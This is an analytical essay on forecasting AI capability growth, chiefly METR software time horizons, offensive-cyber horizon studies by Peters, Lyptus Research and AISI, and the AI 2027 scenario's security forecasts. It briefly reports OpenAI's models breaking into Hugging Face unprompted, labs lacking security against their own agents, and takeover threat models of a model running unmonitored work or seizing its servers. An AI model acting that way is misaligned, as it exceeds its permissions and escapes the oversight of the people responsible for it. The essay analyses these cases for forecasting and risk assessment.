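If a model has a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and *a* is 1, its 80% horizon is 15 minutes and it has a 20% chance of completing a four-hour task. If *a* is 0.5, the 80% horizon is less than 4 minutes. Two forecasts about the same model can therefore differ by a factor of four or more just because one uses the 50% horizon and the other uses the 80% horizon.

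A model may always complete some tasks about as long as its 50% horizon and always fail others. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. In METR's results for tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long the model works on them. AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

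### From a horizon to a date

To make a forecast, analysts plot the horizons of the best models against their release dates and fit an exponential curve:

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/D)

H₀ is the horizon at the start, t is the time since then, and D is the doubling time. To find how long the trend needs to reach a target horizon T, they rearrange the formula:

t = D × log₂(T / H₀)

Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a 50% horizon of 320 minutes in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). A 40-hour working week is 7.5 times as long, or about 2.9 doublings away. At METR's doubling time for the whole period since 2019, about 196 days, the horizon would reach a working week in June 2027. At its doubling time since 2024, 89 days, that would happen in August 2026, ten months earlier.

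Under this formula, errors in D matter more than errors in H₀ when the target is distant. If H₀ is wrong by a factor of two, the date moves by one doubling time, however distant the target, while the same error in D doubles or halves the entire wait. Analysts have to estimate D from a handful of models.

METR chose an exponential curve because it fitted the data from models released between 2019 and March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. It rejected an S-shaped curve, which eventually levels off, because the data showed no sign of slowing. The choice is reasonable for describing the past, but the early part of an S-shaped curve also looks exponential, so a good fit can't show how long the growth will last.

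### METR's doubling times and its problems in 2026

METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and that this growth might have sped up since 2024. In January 2026, METR increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models.

| Models in the trend | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
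|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days, with old estimates for the oldest models |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

On the new tasks, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, though the models had not changed. This made the line between them steeper. METR thinks the added tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty. Horizons would grow about tenfold in a year at the old rate for models since 2024, and about seventeenfold at the new rate.

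Long tasks were a bigger problem, because METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that it thought would take them eight hours or more. Its 95% interval for Opus 4.5's time horizon ran from 170 to 729 minutes. A METR researcher writes in *Time horizon limitations* (2026) that the error has usually been about a factor of two in each direction, and that it makes little sense to care whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

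In March METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that modelling choices mattered more as models came close to solving all the tasks. When METR added an early version of Mythos Preview on 8 May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR's tasks are therefore too short to test the forecast of a 40-hour horizon by August 2026.

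*How to game the METR plot*, an outsider's post on the forum LessWrong, had raised a related concern. It pointed out that the best models of 2025 had horizons of one to four hours, a range with only 14 tasks. The topics of those tasks were public, so an AI company could raise its model's horizon by training on similar problems, even by accident. One reader replied that the case for exponential growth also rests on six years of earlier models and on similar trends in other datasets. The criticism is a good reason to distrust small differences between models, but problems with these 14 tasks can't explain growth that began with GPT-2.

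*METR Time Horizons*, another forum post, predicts that the length of tasks AI can complete will grow more slowly from 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful attempts) takes up a sizeable share of spending on computing. Companies can increase a small budget tenfold much more easily than a large one. METR's tasks are now too short to test this prediction well.

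### Two studies of hacking tasks

Peters's *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* (2025) was a self-funded hobby project. It combined five sets of tasks, from terminal commands that an expert types in about a second to a capture-the-flag challenge that took the fastest team 25 hours. Peters fitted the trend to seven models released between 2019 and mid-2025. The best model succeeded half the time on tasks that take people six minutes, and the task length that models could handle at that success rate had doubled about every five months.

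Peters acknowledged several weaknesses. Each model tried each task only once. Only Cybench had real human times, and he estimated most of the others with help from an AI model because he was not a security professional. The models had probably seen some of the challenges during training. He also found models searching the web for published solutions and restricted their internet access.

He calculated that a six-minute horizon could reach a full week "in a little over five years". If his doubling time is exactly five months, it would take only 3.6 years to reach a 40-hour working week, or 4.5 years to reach a 168-hour week. Rounding the doubling time to five months could explain some of the difference, but not all of it.

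Peters and Jack Payne then set out to fix the main faults. They planned to run each task several times, get time estimates from a security professional, and use tasks based on real vulnerabilities as well as puzzles. According to Peters's funding page, *3 months career transition into AI safety research software engineering*, the work cost about $70,000, including about $10,000 for ten security professionals to take part. The first grant came from Joel Becker, who worked at METR. The two hacking studies both use METR's method and have one researcher in common, so they do not independently confirm METR's trend.

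The larger study, published by Lyptus Research in 2026, used 291 tasks from seven benchmarks, with times calibrated by the ten professionals. Clark (2026) quotes its main results in *Import AI 452*. The horizon doubled every 9.8 months across models released since 2019, but every 5.7 months across those released since 2024. The two best models, GPT-5.3 Codex and Opus 4.6, had 50% horizons of 3.1 and 3.2 hours, above both trend lines. GLM-5, an open-weight model, trailed the best closed models by 5.7 months.

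| | Peters, 2025 | Lyptus Research, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 552 from five datasets | 291 from seven benchmarks |
| Source of human times | Fastest teams for Cybench; mostly AI-assisted estimates elsewhere | Estimates calibrated by ten professionals |
| Main limit on each attempt | 15 or 25 tool uses on capture-the-flag tasks | 2 million tokens |
| Best 50% horizon | 6 minutes | 3.2 hours |
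| Doubling time since 2019 | About 5 months | 9.8 months |
| Doubling time since 2024 | Not given separately | 5.7 months |

### Why six minutes became three hours

The longest horizon Lyptus Research measured was 32 times the longest Peters measured, although the newest models in the two studies were only about eight months apart. At a doubling time of 5.7 months, the horizon grows by a factor of about 2.6 in eight months. Extending Lyptus Research's trend backwards from its best model gives roughly 70 minutes for mid-2025, about twelve times what Peters measured. Most of the difference therefore probably comes from how the two studies measured models.

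Progress in those months may have been faster than the trend. Peters notes that OpenAI's score on CVE-Bench, a test of exploiting flaws in web applications, rose from 40% in August 2025 to 80% in November. But even if the horizon had doubled every three months, eight months would account for only about a sixfold increase.

The rest is most likely due to differences in human times. For Cybench, Peters used the time of the first team to solve each challenge in the original competition, and he used these times as a guide when estimating other tasks. The teams were some of the best in the world, often with several people working at once, so an ordinary professional working alone would usually need longer. If researchers double the human time for each task, a model that solves the same tasks has double the horizon.

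*Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a third-party summary of the Lyptus study, lists the times for each benchmark. The InterCode-CTF challenges, which are meant for beginners, ran from 10 seconds to 10 minutes in Peters's study but from 4.5 to 41 minutes in the Lyptus study. The time for the shortest Cybench task rose from 2 minutes to 37, but the time for the longest fell from 25 hours to about 6, so professionals did not give longer times for everything. Lyptus Research may also have left out some tasks, which would change these ranges even if no estimates had changed.

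Limits on the models explain another part. Peters stopped each attempt at a capture-the-flag challenge after 15 or 25 uses of a tool, such as running a command. A person working for several hours would run far more commands than that, so a capable model could fail a long challenge only because it reached the limit. Lyptus Research limited tokens instead. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 hours with 2 million tokens to 10.5 hours with 10 million.

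At 5.7 months per doubling, that increase equals about ten months of progress. The increase may overstate the effect of the budget because, according to the third-party summary, Lyptus Research re-ran only the tasks the model had failed. A model with a 50% chance on each of two independent attempts succeeds at least once 75% of the time, so some of the gain could come from having a second try. Re-running the successes as well would have shown how much of the gain came from that.

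The two doubling times also agree less closely than they appear to. Peters's five months is close to Lyptus Research's 5.7, but his figure covers models since 2019, for which the later study found 9.8 months. The difference seems to come from the oldest models. Extending Peters's trend back from six minutes gives GPT-2 a horizon of about a thirtieth of a second, far less than the half-second his shortest task took. The Decoder reports that the later study put GPT-2 at about 30 seconds. A lower starting point makes growth look faster, and neither figure is much use for judging the models that matter for forecasts today. The trend since 2024 is a better guide, though it is based on fewer models.

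### Testing the method on AISI's estimates

AISI's estimates provide a clearer test, because two much stronger models appeared soon after it made them. AISI uses self-contained tasks in which a model must find and exploit weaknesses, for example by working out how a program functions without its source code. It timed experts on over a third of the tasks and used experts' time estimates for the others. It limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens to compare models over time.

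In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of tasks that AI models can complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, when models trained to reason at length first appeared. It had estimated a doubling time of 8 months the previous November. Leaving out any one model gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so the trend doesn't depend on a single model.

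AISI gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an example. Under its test conditions, this model would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. Anthropic released it in late September 2025, about six and a quarter months before it announced Mythos Preview. Growth from 16 minutes over that period gives:

- with an 8-month doubling time, 16 × 2^(6.25/8) ≈ 28 minutes
- with a 4.7-month doubling time, 16 × 2^(6.25/4.7) ≈ 40 minutes

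AISI estimated that six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, even with the token limit. GPT-5.5 completed five on every attempt, and the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the limit.

If the 80% horizon of Mythos Preview was at least eight hours, it was at least 30 times that of Sonnet 4.5. The 4.7-month trend would have reached eight hours in about September 2027, and the 8-month trend in January 2029. On that assumption, the two forecasts were about 17 and 33 months too late, a large error for a projection over half a year.

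This calculation has several weaknesses. One is that it starts from a single model, Sonnet 4.5, which may be above or below the trend line for all models. If the line was at 32 minutes when Sonnet 4.5 came out, the faster trend would have reached 80 minutes by April 2026. To reach eight hours by then, it would have needed to start at about 190 minutes, twelve times Sonnet 4.5's estimated horizon. The choice of starting model can therefore explain some of the error, but hardly all of it.

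Six tasks is also a very small sample. If Mythos Preview could solve only 61% of all tasks of this kind and length, it would still solve all six in a random sample about 5% of the time, and repeated attempts at the same six would not reveal that they happened to be easy for it. The results therefore do not prove that its 80% horizon is above eight hours. Because Mythos Preview almost never failed on the longest tasks, AISI could not tell where the model's success rate starts to fall, so the upper estimates of its horizon are very uncertain.

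AISI also had few human timings for these six tasks. If it overestimated their length by a factor of two, the tasks would still take four hours, six times the 40 minutes that the faster trend implied. The estimates would have to be about twelve times too long to close the gap.

The token limit has the opposite effect. AISI says the limit understates what models can do and that recent models gain most from larger token budgets. Without the limit, models succeeded so often that AISI couldn't calculate a horizon. A looser limit would probably have increased the trend's error.

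AISI calls its exponential trend an imperfect model, "not a future prediction, nor a fixed law", and it published the February estimate only in May, after both models had appeared. The test is therefore a poor measure of AISI's skill as a forecaster, but it does show how someone who used the best available cyber trend to plan six months ahead would have fared.

### Did the models of 2026 break the trend?

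AISI could not tell whether the two models marked a one-off jump or the start of faster growth. Others disagreed about whether there was an unusual jump. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic and OpenAI, said that the cyber abilities of models such as Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 followed a longstanding trend and were not an unexpected leap.

Epoch AI's evidence suggests the opposite. Its combined index, the Cyber-ECI, puts models on a single scale even when they have taken different tests. On that scale, the best models' scores had risen in a roughly straight line since early 2025. A model is seven months ahead of trend if the line would not reach its score until seven months later.

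The seven-month lead that Epoch AI found for the April version of Mythos Preview is unlikely to be due to chance, because its 90% interval excludes zero. The interval for GPT-5.5, 1 to 5 months, also excludes zero. Much of the jump came from newer and harder tests, including two tests of exploit writing and AISI's simulated networks. Older tests such as Cybench had become too easy to show much improvement.

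The index uses AISI's capture-the-flag results and some of Lyptus Research's runs, so it is not a fully independent check on the time-horizon studies. It also combines tests with different rules, and some tests count a success if any of 8 or 16 attempts works. Epoch AI adjusted the maximum score on two tests to account for tasks that seemed faulty or impossible. For one of the tests, it checked that different adjustments made little difference to the result.

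Epoch AI's estimate of a seven-month lead is much smaller than the error in the AISI example. If both trends measured the same ability, a seven-month lead at AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months would give Mythos Preview an 80% horizon of just under two hours. Even a 13-month lead, the top of Epoch AI's interval, would give a horizon of about four and a half hours, but the model solved every task of eight hours or more.

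Sonnet 4.5 may have been below AISI's trend line, and the estimated times for the long tasks may make them look harder than they are. The index may also be too low, because it omits the first completion of Cooling Tower and some of Anthropic's latest exploit results. A lead of several months seems well supported, but a lead of 17 months depends on the estimated lengths of six tasks being accurate.

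METR's software results are closer to the Frontier Model Forum's view. When AISI fitted a trend to METR's 80% horizons since late 2024, it found a doubling time of 4.2 months without Mythos Preview and 4.0 months with it. A model far off the trend would have changed the doubling time more. However, METR tested an early version of Mythos Preview, not the stronger April version.

The two sides may also mean different things by "the trend". The length of software tasks AI can complete kept doubling about every four months, roughly as that trend predicted, but AI's performance on hacking tests improved faster than its previous rate. The Frontier Model Forum's example of an accurate forecast, described earlier, was about general software engineering, so it doesn't settle the dispute about exploits.

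Later models have stayed above the earlier trend. In July 2026 Epoch AI added GPT-5.6 Sol to its index and described it and Mythos as very large leaps above that trend. Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real systems, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. These results make it less likely that the jump was isolated to one company. They can't be used to calculate a new doubling time, because Irregular groups its challenges by predicted difficulty and not by how long they take people.

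Two data points, Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos Preview, are too few to replace the old trend. Between them, the 80% horizon rose from 16 minutes to eight hours in six and a quarter months, which means it doubled about every five and a half weeks. At that rate, it would pass 5,000 hours, more than two years of full-time work, by April 2027. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, it would be about 47 hours by then. Both calculations start from the same eight-hour figure, which is unproven.

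### What a horizon cannot tell

Even an accurate horizon would not measure how well a model does against a well-defended system, because AISI's tasks are self-contained, while a real defender can notice the attacker, change a password or disconnect a machine. AISI is building tests with active defences.

METR has found similar limits in software. Its tasks have clear instructions and can be scored by a program, while real work is often vague and involves other people. In its first study, AI agents did worse on the messier tasks, and their results fell substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. Horizons also vary between fields, and METR found that those for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software.

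A 50% or even an 80% horizon is also a poor guide to which tasks a model can complete 99% of the time. A 99% horizon may matter more to a company that wants to install patches without checking each one, but METR does not report one because measuring it would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could ruin the result.

Finding vulnerabilities fits the method poorly for a different reason. METR does not count 1,000 one-hour problems as a 1,000-hour task, because many people, or many copies of a model, could divide them up. Searching a large program for flaws can often be divided in the same way, as in Anthropic's thousand runs on OpenBSD, described earlier. A model with a modest time horizon could find many flaws if someone paid for enough runs, so the horizon is a better guide to whether AI can carry out long exploits and multi-step attacks than to how many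 flaws it will find.

All three cyber series also measure attack skills. Peters listed comparing attack and defence horizons as an idea for later work. Without that comparison, a doubling time for hacking can't show when AI will repair flaws faster than attackers exploit them.

Forecasting when AI will be able to do a particular job also requires knowing how long the job takes people. The table uses Lyptus Research's figures to project when a model would have a 50% chance of writing a hypothetical exploit that takes a specialist 480 hours, about three months of full-time work. It starts from GPT-5.3 Codex, released in February 2026.

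| Starting horizon | Doubling every 5.7 months | Doubling every 9.8 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 hours (2 million tokens) | July 2029 | January 2032 |
| 10.5 hours (10 million tokens) | September 2028 | August 2030 |

These dates span more than three years, even though they all come from one study and one assumed task length. If the exploit actually takes 1,920 hours, each date moves later by two doublings, which is 11 months at the faster rate and 20 months at the slower one.

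The dates are close to the GovAI survey's medians for elite exploits, but this gives little support to either forecast. The survey asked what moderately skilled hackers could do with AI, while time horizons are based on how long a specialist needs without it. Using horizons to forecast the survey's threshold would require knowing how long elite exploits take to develop, and the governments and companies that make them rarely publish such figures.

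## Scenarios and government assessments

A trend line gives a date for one ability, while a scenario is a dated story about many abilities and how companies and governments use them. Government assessments are usually broader and vaguer, and express probabilities in words such as "unlikely". The best-known scenario is *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025 with a supplement on hacking. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) made its main forecasts about AI in January 2024 and May 2025.

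### How *AI 2027* measures hacking skill

*AI 2027* follows two fictional companies, OpenBrain in the US and DeepCent in China, until AI takes over AI research in 2027. Its supplement, *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), defines a "hacking horizon". An AI has a horizon of five hours if it can solve half of the hacking tasks that a top professional team of five would need five hours to solve, without costing more than the team.

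To forecast it, Dean first fitted an S-shaped curve to scores on Cybench. He assumed that real hacking is harder than a puzzle with a known solution, because a team might have to try five approaches before one works. The fastest human team took about 25 hours on Cybench's hardest task, so he divided that time by five and treated a perfect score as a hacking horizon of five hours.

Cybench can't measure anything beyond that point, so Dean assumed that hacking skill would rise with how much AI speeds up AI research. The table gives his forecasts for OpenBrain's best internal model and the doubling time each step implies.

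| Date | Cybench score | Hacking horizon | Doubling time since previous date |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 40% | 10 minutes | – |
| December 2025 | 80% | 50 minutes | 5.2 months |
| December 2026 | 100% | 5 hours | 4.6 months |
| April 2027 | – | 24 hours | 1.8 months |
| August 2027 | – | 400 hours | 1 month |
| December 2027 | – | 200,000 hours | 2 weeks |

Until the end of 2026, this is an ordinary trend forecast. Its doubling time for 2026 is almost the same as the 4.7 months that AISI estimated ten months after Dean published, although AISI used an 80% success rate. The extraordinary numbers for 2027 depend on AI research speeding up 500-fold between December 2026 and December 2027, and on hacking skill keeping pace, so someone could accept the first half of the table without accepting the second.

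Dean also converts the horizon into a number of hackers. A 400-hour horizon for five people is 2,000 hours of work, so he says the AI of August 2027 could do as much in a day as 250 top hackers. But he defines this measure by a 95% success rate and calculates it from a horizon based on a 50% success rate. With the success curve from the previous section and *a* set to 1, the 95% horizon is a nineteenth of the 50% horizon, which would reduce 250 hackers to about 13.

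### The hacking forecast against the record

Dean forecast a Cybench score of 80% for December 2025, and the best reported score was 82%. The median forecast in AI Digest's survey, which closed about two months before Dean published, was 62%. Dean's forecast was for an internal model that could submit up to ten answers per task, so the match may be less close than it looks. By the spring of 2026, Cybench was too easy to be a useful test of the best models, which fits his forecast of 100% by December.

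The hacking horizon is harder to check because nobody has timed teams of five. Dean multiplies his figures by five to get a rough equivalent in hours of one person's work, which puts his forecast for February 2026 at 5.6 hours. Lyptus Research measured 3.1 hours for GPT-5.3 Codex, released that month, and 10.5 hours with a larger token budget, so the forecast falls between the two measurements.

By May the models seem to have moved ahead of Dean's path. The newer version of Mythos Preview had completed AISI's simulated attack on a company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, in most of its attempts. Dean's path reaches 20 hours of one person's work in November 2026, about six months later. However, the network had no defenders, and AISI's experts may be slower than Dean's "top professionals". Both differences make the models look more capable, so it is safer to conclude that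 attack skill has at least kept up with *AI 2027* than that it is six months ahead.

The main scenario makes a similar claim in words. Agent-2, the model OpenBrain has in early 2027, is almost as good at hacking as the best humans, and thousands of copies of it can run at once. If Mythos Preview, which found thousands of zero-days, counts as equivalent, this hacking ability arrived about a year early. But Agent-2 also does much of OpenBrain's research, and finding many flaws doesn't show that a model can do research.

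Progress on defence has been slower than *AI 2027* predicted. Dean uses RAND's five-level scale to rate how well companies protect their models. Level 3 means security against criminal syndicates and insiders, and OpenBrain reaches it in 2026 in the scenario. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project judged that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had reached level 3, because neither was secure against its own AI agents. It added that their security might be better against theft of model weights alone, which is what Dean's forecast covers.

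Dean also put a 1% chance on "partial subversion" by OpenBrain's December 2026 model, meaning that the model controls enough computers to run unmonitored work, and humans either don't notice or can't stop it without shutting the machines down. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models may not meet this definition, but it suggests that the chance of something similar in 2026 was higher than 1%. A single event can't show how much higher.

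### What the security professionals decided

Dean used two anonymous polls for the parts of his forecast about theft, spying, sabotage and loss of control, but the hacking horizon does not come from polling.

At a workshop in Berkeley in November 2024, 27 of the 30 participants answered the first poll. Of those 27, 78% agreed that a state would most likely steal a leading AI model from a US company before 2030, and 63% agreed that no company would reach level 5 (security against the most capable states) without legal pressure and government help. The second poll, in January 2025, had only ten participants. They estimated that an AI would need a hacking horizon of around a year of work to take over the servers it ran on. In the scenario, OpenBrain's AI reaches that horizon in October 2027.

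Dean then changed some of the answers to fit the story. The ten participants gave a 41.5% chance that a very large AI data centre would meet level 5 before 2028. Dean has OpenBrain reach level 5 in December 2027, because AI progress is faster and the government is more involved in the scenario than the participants may have expected. This is a fair way to keep a scenario consistent, but it means the result isn't the professionals' forecast.

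### How the authors graded themselves

In early 2026, AI Futures Project compared its AI 2027 scenario's predictions for 2025 with what happened. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) gives each numerical prediction a pace, where 1 means that events moved as fast as predicted and 0.5 means half as fast. Overall, the project estimated that progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace.

One of the largest misses in AI 2027 was on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs. The scenario predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. The scenario predicted OpenAI's revenue well, forecasting $18 billion a year when the actual figure was about $20 billion.

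The overall figure of 58% to 66% averages the predictions by category so that computing power, the subject of seven of the 15, doesn't dominate. Weighting each prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

Their post did not discuss Dean's Cybench forecast, one of the scenario's most accurate predictions about security. It graded only the claim that the training that taught Agent-1, OpenBrain's model of late 2025, to write code would also make it "a good hacker". They found AI very strong at helping human hackers but were unsure how well it could hack alone. They had set no test for "good", so the grade is their own impression. Mythos Preview removed much of the doubt about two months later. The newsletter *AI #190* describes an example of AI helping human hackers from October 2026, when a group using ChatGPT built a complete exploit for Chrome in six days and claimed a $250,000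 bounty.

By August the estimated pace had risen to 70–90%. The new calculation excluded old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark forecasts. One of those forecasts was for SWE-bench Verified, so part of the apparent speed-up may come from the change of method.

### Why a detailed story tends to run early

*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), a reader's review, found that the scenario's predictions for August 2025 had roughly come true by the end of September. Other readers disputed the size of the delay, and one pointed out that a forecast built by repeatedly choosing the most likely next step will usually be too early.

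Suppose a scenario has five steps, each with a 60% chance of taking three months and a 40% chance of taking nine. If the writer picks the more likely duration for every step, the scenario will last 15 months. But there is only about an 8% chance that all five steps are quick, and the average total is 27 months. The errors do not cancel because steps can overrun by much more than they can finish early.

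Lifland, one of the scenario's authors, replied that they did not follow this recipe exactly and also aimed for a plausible overall path. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, he said that vague statements are more likely to be true, but a detailed story gives people specific hypotheses to examine, even if each one is unlikely. The scenario's timing roughly matched lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median date when the team began writing. By publication, his median had moved to 2028, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* suggested reading the scenario as an unusually fast case, at about the 80th percentile.

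A scenario is therefore a poor source for a single date and more useful for showing how one event might cause another. Those causal links can be checked separately. The "good hacker" sentence is a causal claim that when companies train AI to write code, it also learns to hack. Anthropic likewise described the hacking skills of Mythos Preview as a by-product of better coding and reasoning. Another link, in which China steals a leading model and the US government then tightens security, is set in 2027 and can't be judged yet.

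### Successive dates for an automated coder

The leap that Dean forecasts for 2027 depends on AI speeding up AI research, so the authors' later dates for that speedup also matter to security. Those dates are mostly for the "automated coder", the point at which a leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. *AI 2027* used a slightly more demanding milestone, the superhuman coder, and placed it in March 2027.

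| Forecast published | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| Around the start of 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier than in April | Slightly earlier than in April |

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the April change mainly to METR's time horizons growing faster than the authors expected. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He was also impressed by Opus 4.6 and lowered the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. The lower horizon requirement is a judgement about what the job involves, and no benchmark can confirm it.

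Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, therefore added a method that relies less on time horizons. It starts from *u*, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers, and assumes that the gain, *u* − 1, grows exponentially:

t = D × log₂[(u_AC − 1) / (u₀ − 1)]

Here D is the doubling time of the gain, u₀ is today's speed-up and u_AC is the speed-up at which the automated coder arrives. Kokotajlo estimated u₀ at 2, u_AC at 20 and D at five months. The gain therefore has to grow 19-fold, which takes about 21 months and puts the automated coder's arrival in May 2028.

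The date is sensitive to the starting value. Kokotajlo considered 1.04, from a METR study, to be roughly the lowest plausible speed-up, and starting there moves the date to the spring of 2030. The doubling time is also uncertain because it relies on surveys of Anthropic's staff, whose estimates of their own speed-up rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. People may overestimate how much a tool helps them. The authors replied that a constant bias would not create a rising trend, but this answers the objection only if the bias did not grow as excitement grew.

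The authors gained some confidence because three methods, based on time horizons, speed-ups and revenue, gave similar dates. But they chose the inputs for all three and admitted they might have leaned unconsciously towards their existing views, so the agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three independent forecasts would be.

### The November 2026 update

The newest forecast moved much further. On 5 November METR published the results of four of its researchers' 11-week stay at Anthropic. They estimated that the company was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

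Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months earlier than *AI 2027* had projected. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. A company would rather rely on such an AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had estimated a 50% chance of reaching this point by the end of 2028.

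The update contains a forecast that appears to have failed badly. In August, Kokotajlo's version of the model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November. If METR's estimate is right, the forecast's Brier score is at least 0.92, where 1 is the worst possible score. But if the true acceleration is near the bottom of METR's range, the forecast did not fail.

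Outsiders can't easily tell which is true. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, which the company said could help competitors. It also reports that some critics doubt METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. *Quickly, There's No Time*, a reply to the update, agrees with its direction but puts the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

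The update means Dean's second assumption can be tested soon. If AI research is five months ahead of the scenario and hacking skill follows it, the horizon should already be close to 24 hours of team time and should double roughly every month. If hacking scores keep growing at their old rate in the first half of 2027, either METR's estimate is too high or Dean was wrong to assume that hacking skill follows AI research.

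### The UK's assessments and their verbal probabilities

The NCSC, part of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, uses words with fixed meanings to express probability in its forecasts. On the UK government's scale, "unlikely" means a probability of about 25–35%, "highly likely" 80–90%, and "almost certain" 95% or more. The forecasts can therefore be scored, at least in principle.

The January 2024 assessment by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, covered the period to 2025. The NCSC thought AI would help most with tasks such as phishing. It judged that AI was likely to make vulnerability research and exploit development more efficient, but that this work would still depend on human experts. It therefore thought it highly likely that only attackers who were already capable would benefit from these efficiency gains. Training an AI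 to do more would require good exploit data, which few groups outside the most capable states had.

That judgement appears correct for the period it covered, based on RAND's 2025 test of chatbots. Counting the forecast as correct gives a Brier score between 0.01 and 0.04. The same judgement would have been wrong by April 2026, when agents could solve RAND's challenges. The NCSC had expected scarce exploit data to limit attackers, but general training in coding gave AI models much of the skill.

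In *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, the NCSC judged it highly likely that the most significant change would come from AI-assisted vulnerability research and exploit development. It also expected AI to shorten the time between when a flaw is disclosed and when it is exploited, which had already fallen to days. Mythos Preview's rapid exploits for newly patched Windows flaws seem to support both judgements. But Mythos Preview is a restricted model, so its results don't show whether attackers are doing what the NCSC forecast.

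The NCSC also judged that fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyberattacks were unlikely before 2027, and that skilled people would have to stay involved. With weeks left until 2027, whether this forecast holds depends on how one reads it. Humans still did part of the work in the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025, but OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 without anyone telling them to.

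The second case seems to fit the forecast's exact wording, but the NCSC was writing about threats from states and criminals, not a company's own test that went wrong. The score is between 0.42 and 0.56 if the break-in counts, and between 0.06 and 0.12 if it does not and nothing else qualifies by the end of the year. The choice between these two reasonable readings affects the score far more than whether "unlikely" meant 25% or 35%.

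Claims that combine several conditions share this problem. An attack counts only if it is automated, complete and advanced, and people can disagree about each condition. A forecaster could avoid most of the disagreement by giving a separate probability for each condition and naming in advance who will decide whether it was met.

### Assessments that give no dates

The *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and backed by about 30 governments, is more cautious still. The January 2025 edition described AI as capable of cybersecurity tasks of low and medium complexity. The February 2026 edition described systems that could find vulnerabilities and write malicious code. Both left open whether attackers or defenders would benefit more. They mainly review evidence and give no dated probabilities for security skills, so they can't be scored as forecasts.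 Readers who nonetheless took the 2025 description as a guide to the next 18 months would have been badly surprised.

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) describes five levels of AI, from today's systems through reliable and expert ones to systems that break limits now thought to be fixed. Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University, considers what would change at each level but doesn't predict when AI will reach it. He collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage in cyber conflict and nine that defenders do. He concluded that AI will strengthen some and weaken others, and that there is no single answer for the balance as a whole.

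Some of his arguments match what has happened since. Defenders face more bureaucracy and need their changes to be reliable, which would help explain why most of the flaws Anthropic reported still have no known patch. Defenders also control their own systems, an advantage Mozilla used to fix hundreds of flaws in one release. A conditional assessment like this stays useful even when forecast dates turn out wrong, but nobody can judge whether it was early or late.

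### Sceptics who gave dates

The NCSC's two assessments are security specialists' clearest dated forecasts of slow progress. Most other sceptics who gave dates wrote about AI in general.

FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that helped write the timelines forecast for *AI 2027*, expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as its co-authors did. It cited the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who said the bottleneck for coding agents was "actually making it work". Superhuman coders do not exist yet, so the forecast is unresolved.

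*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* makes the best case for slow progress with data from late 2026. It starts from the point that real work is messier than tasks a program can grade, which METR also acknowledges. Between June and October 2026, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's systems completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly than *AI 2027* or METR's trend implied. On this view, even an accurate forecast of benchmark scores is misleading about what AI can do in a company.

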